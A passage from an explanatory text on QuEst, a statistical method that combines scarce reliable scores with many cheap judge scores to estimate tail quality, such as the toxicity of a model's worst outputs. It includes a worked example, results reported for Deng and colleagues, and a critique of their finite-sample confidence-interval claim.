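where each term is the same measure computed from the scores indicated. Suppose toxicologists rate 300 outputs and the average of the worst quarter is 0.40. A cheap judge gives 0.30 for the same measure on those 300 outputs and 0.35 on 10,000 others. The small sample therefore seems to contain too few bad outputs. With λ = 0.5, the estimate rises to 0.425.

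QuEst sets λ from the data to minimise the estimated variance. If the less reliable scores are uninformative, λ is close to zero and the estimate depends on the reliable scores. In large samples, the variance falls by the fraction ρ²/(1 + n/N), where ρ is the correlation between the reliable and less reliable estimates from the same outputs.

Deng and colleagues tested QuEst on answers from eight language models to red-team prompts. They treated toxicity scores from Llama 3.1 70B as reliable and those from the smaller Llama 3.1 8B as imperfect. QuEst ranked the eight models by the average toxicity of their worst quarter of answers more accurately than the reliable scores alone did, and it helped more when the two scorers agreed. The improvement varied by task. QuEst roughly halved the error on gene measurements with 100 reliable values, but reduced the squared error by only 7% when estimating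 the quality of the worst news summaries.

Deng and colleagues call their confidence intervals finite-sample, but the proof relies on the central limit theorem, which applies as the samples become large. With 300 reliable scores, only about three outputs lie in the worst 1%, so the normal approximation is doubtful for a 99% quantile. The gain would probably also be modest there. If only half of the outputs in the toxicologists' worst 1% are also in the cheap judge's worst 1%, the variance falls by about a quarter, even with 10,000 cheap scores. (This is a calculation from the large-sample formula, not a published result.)
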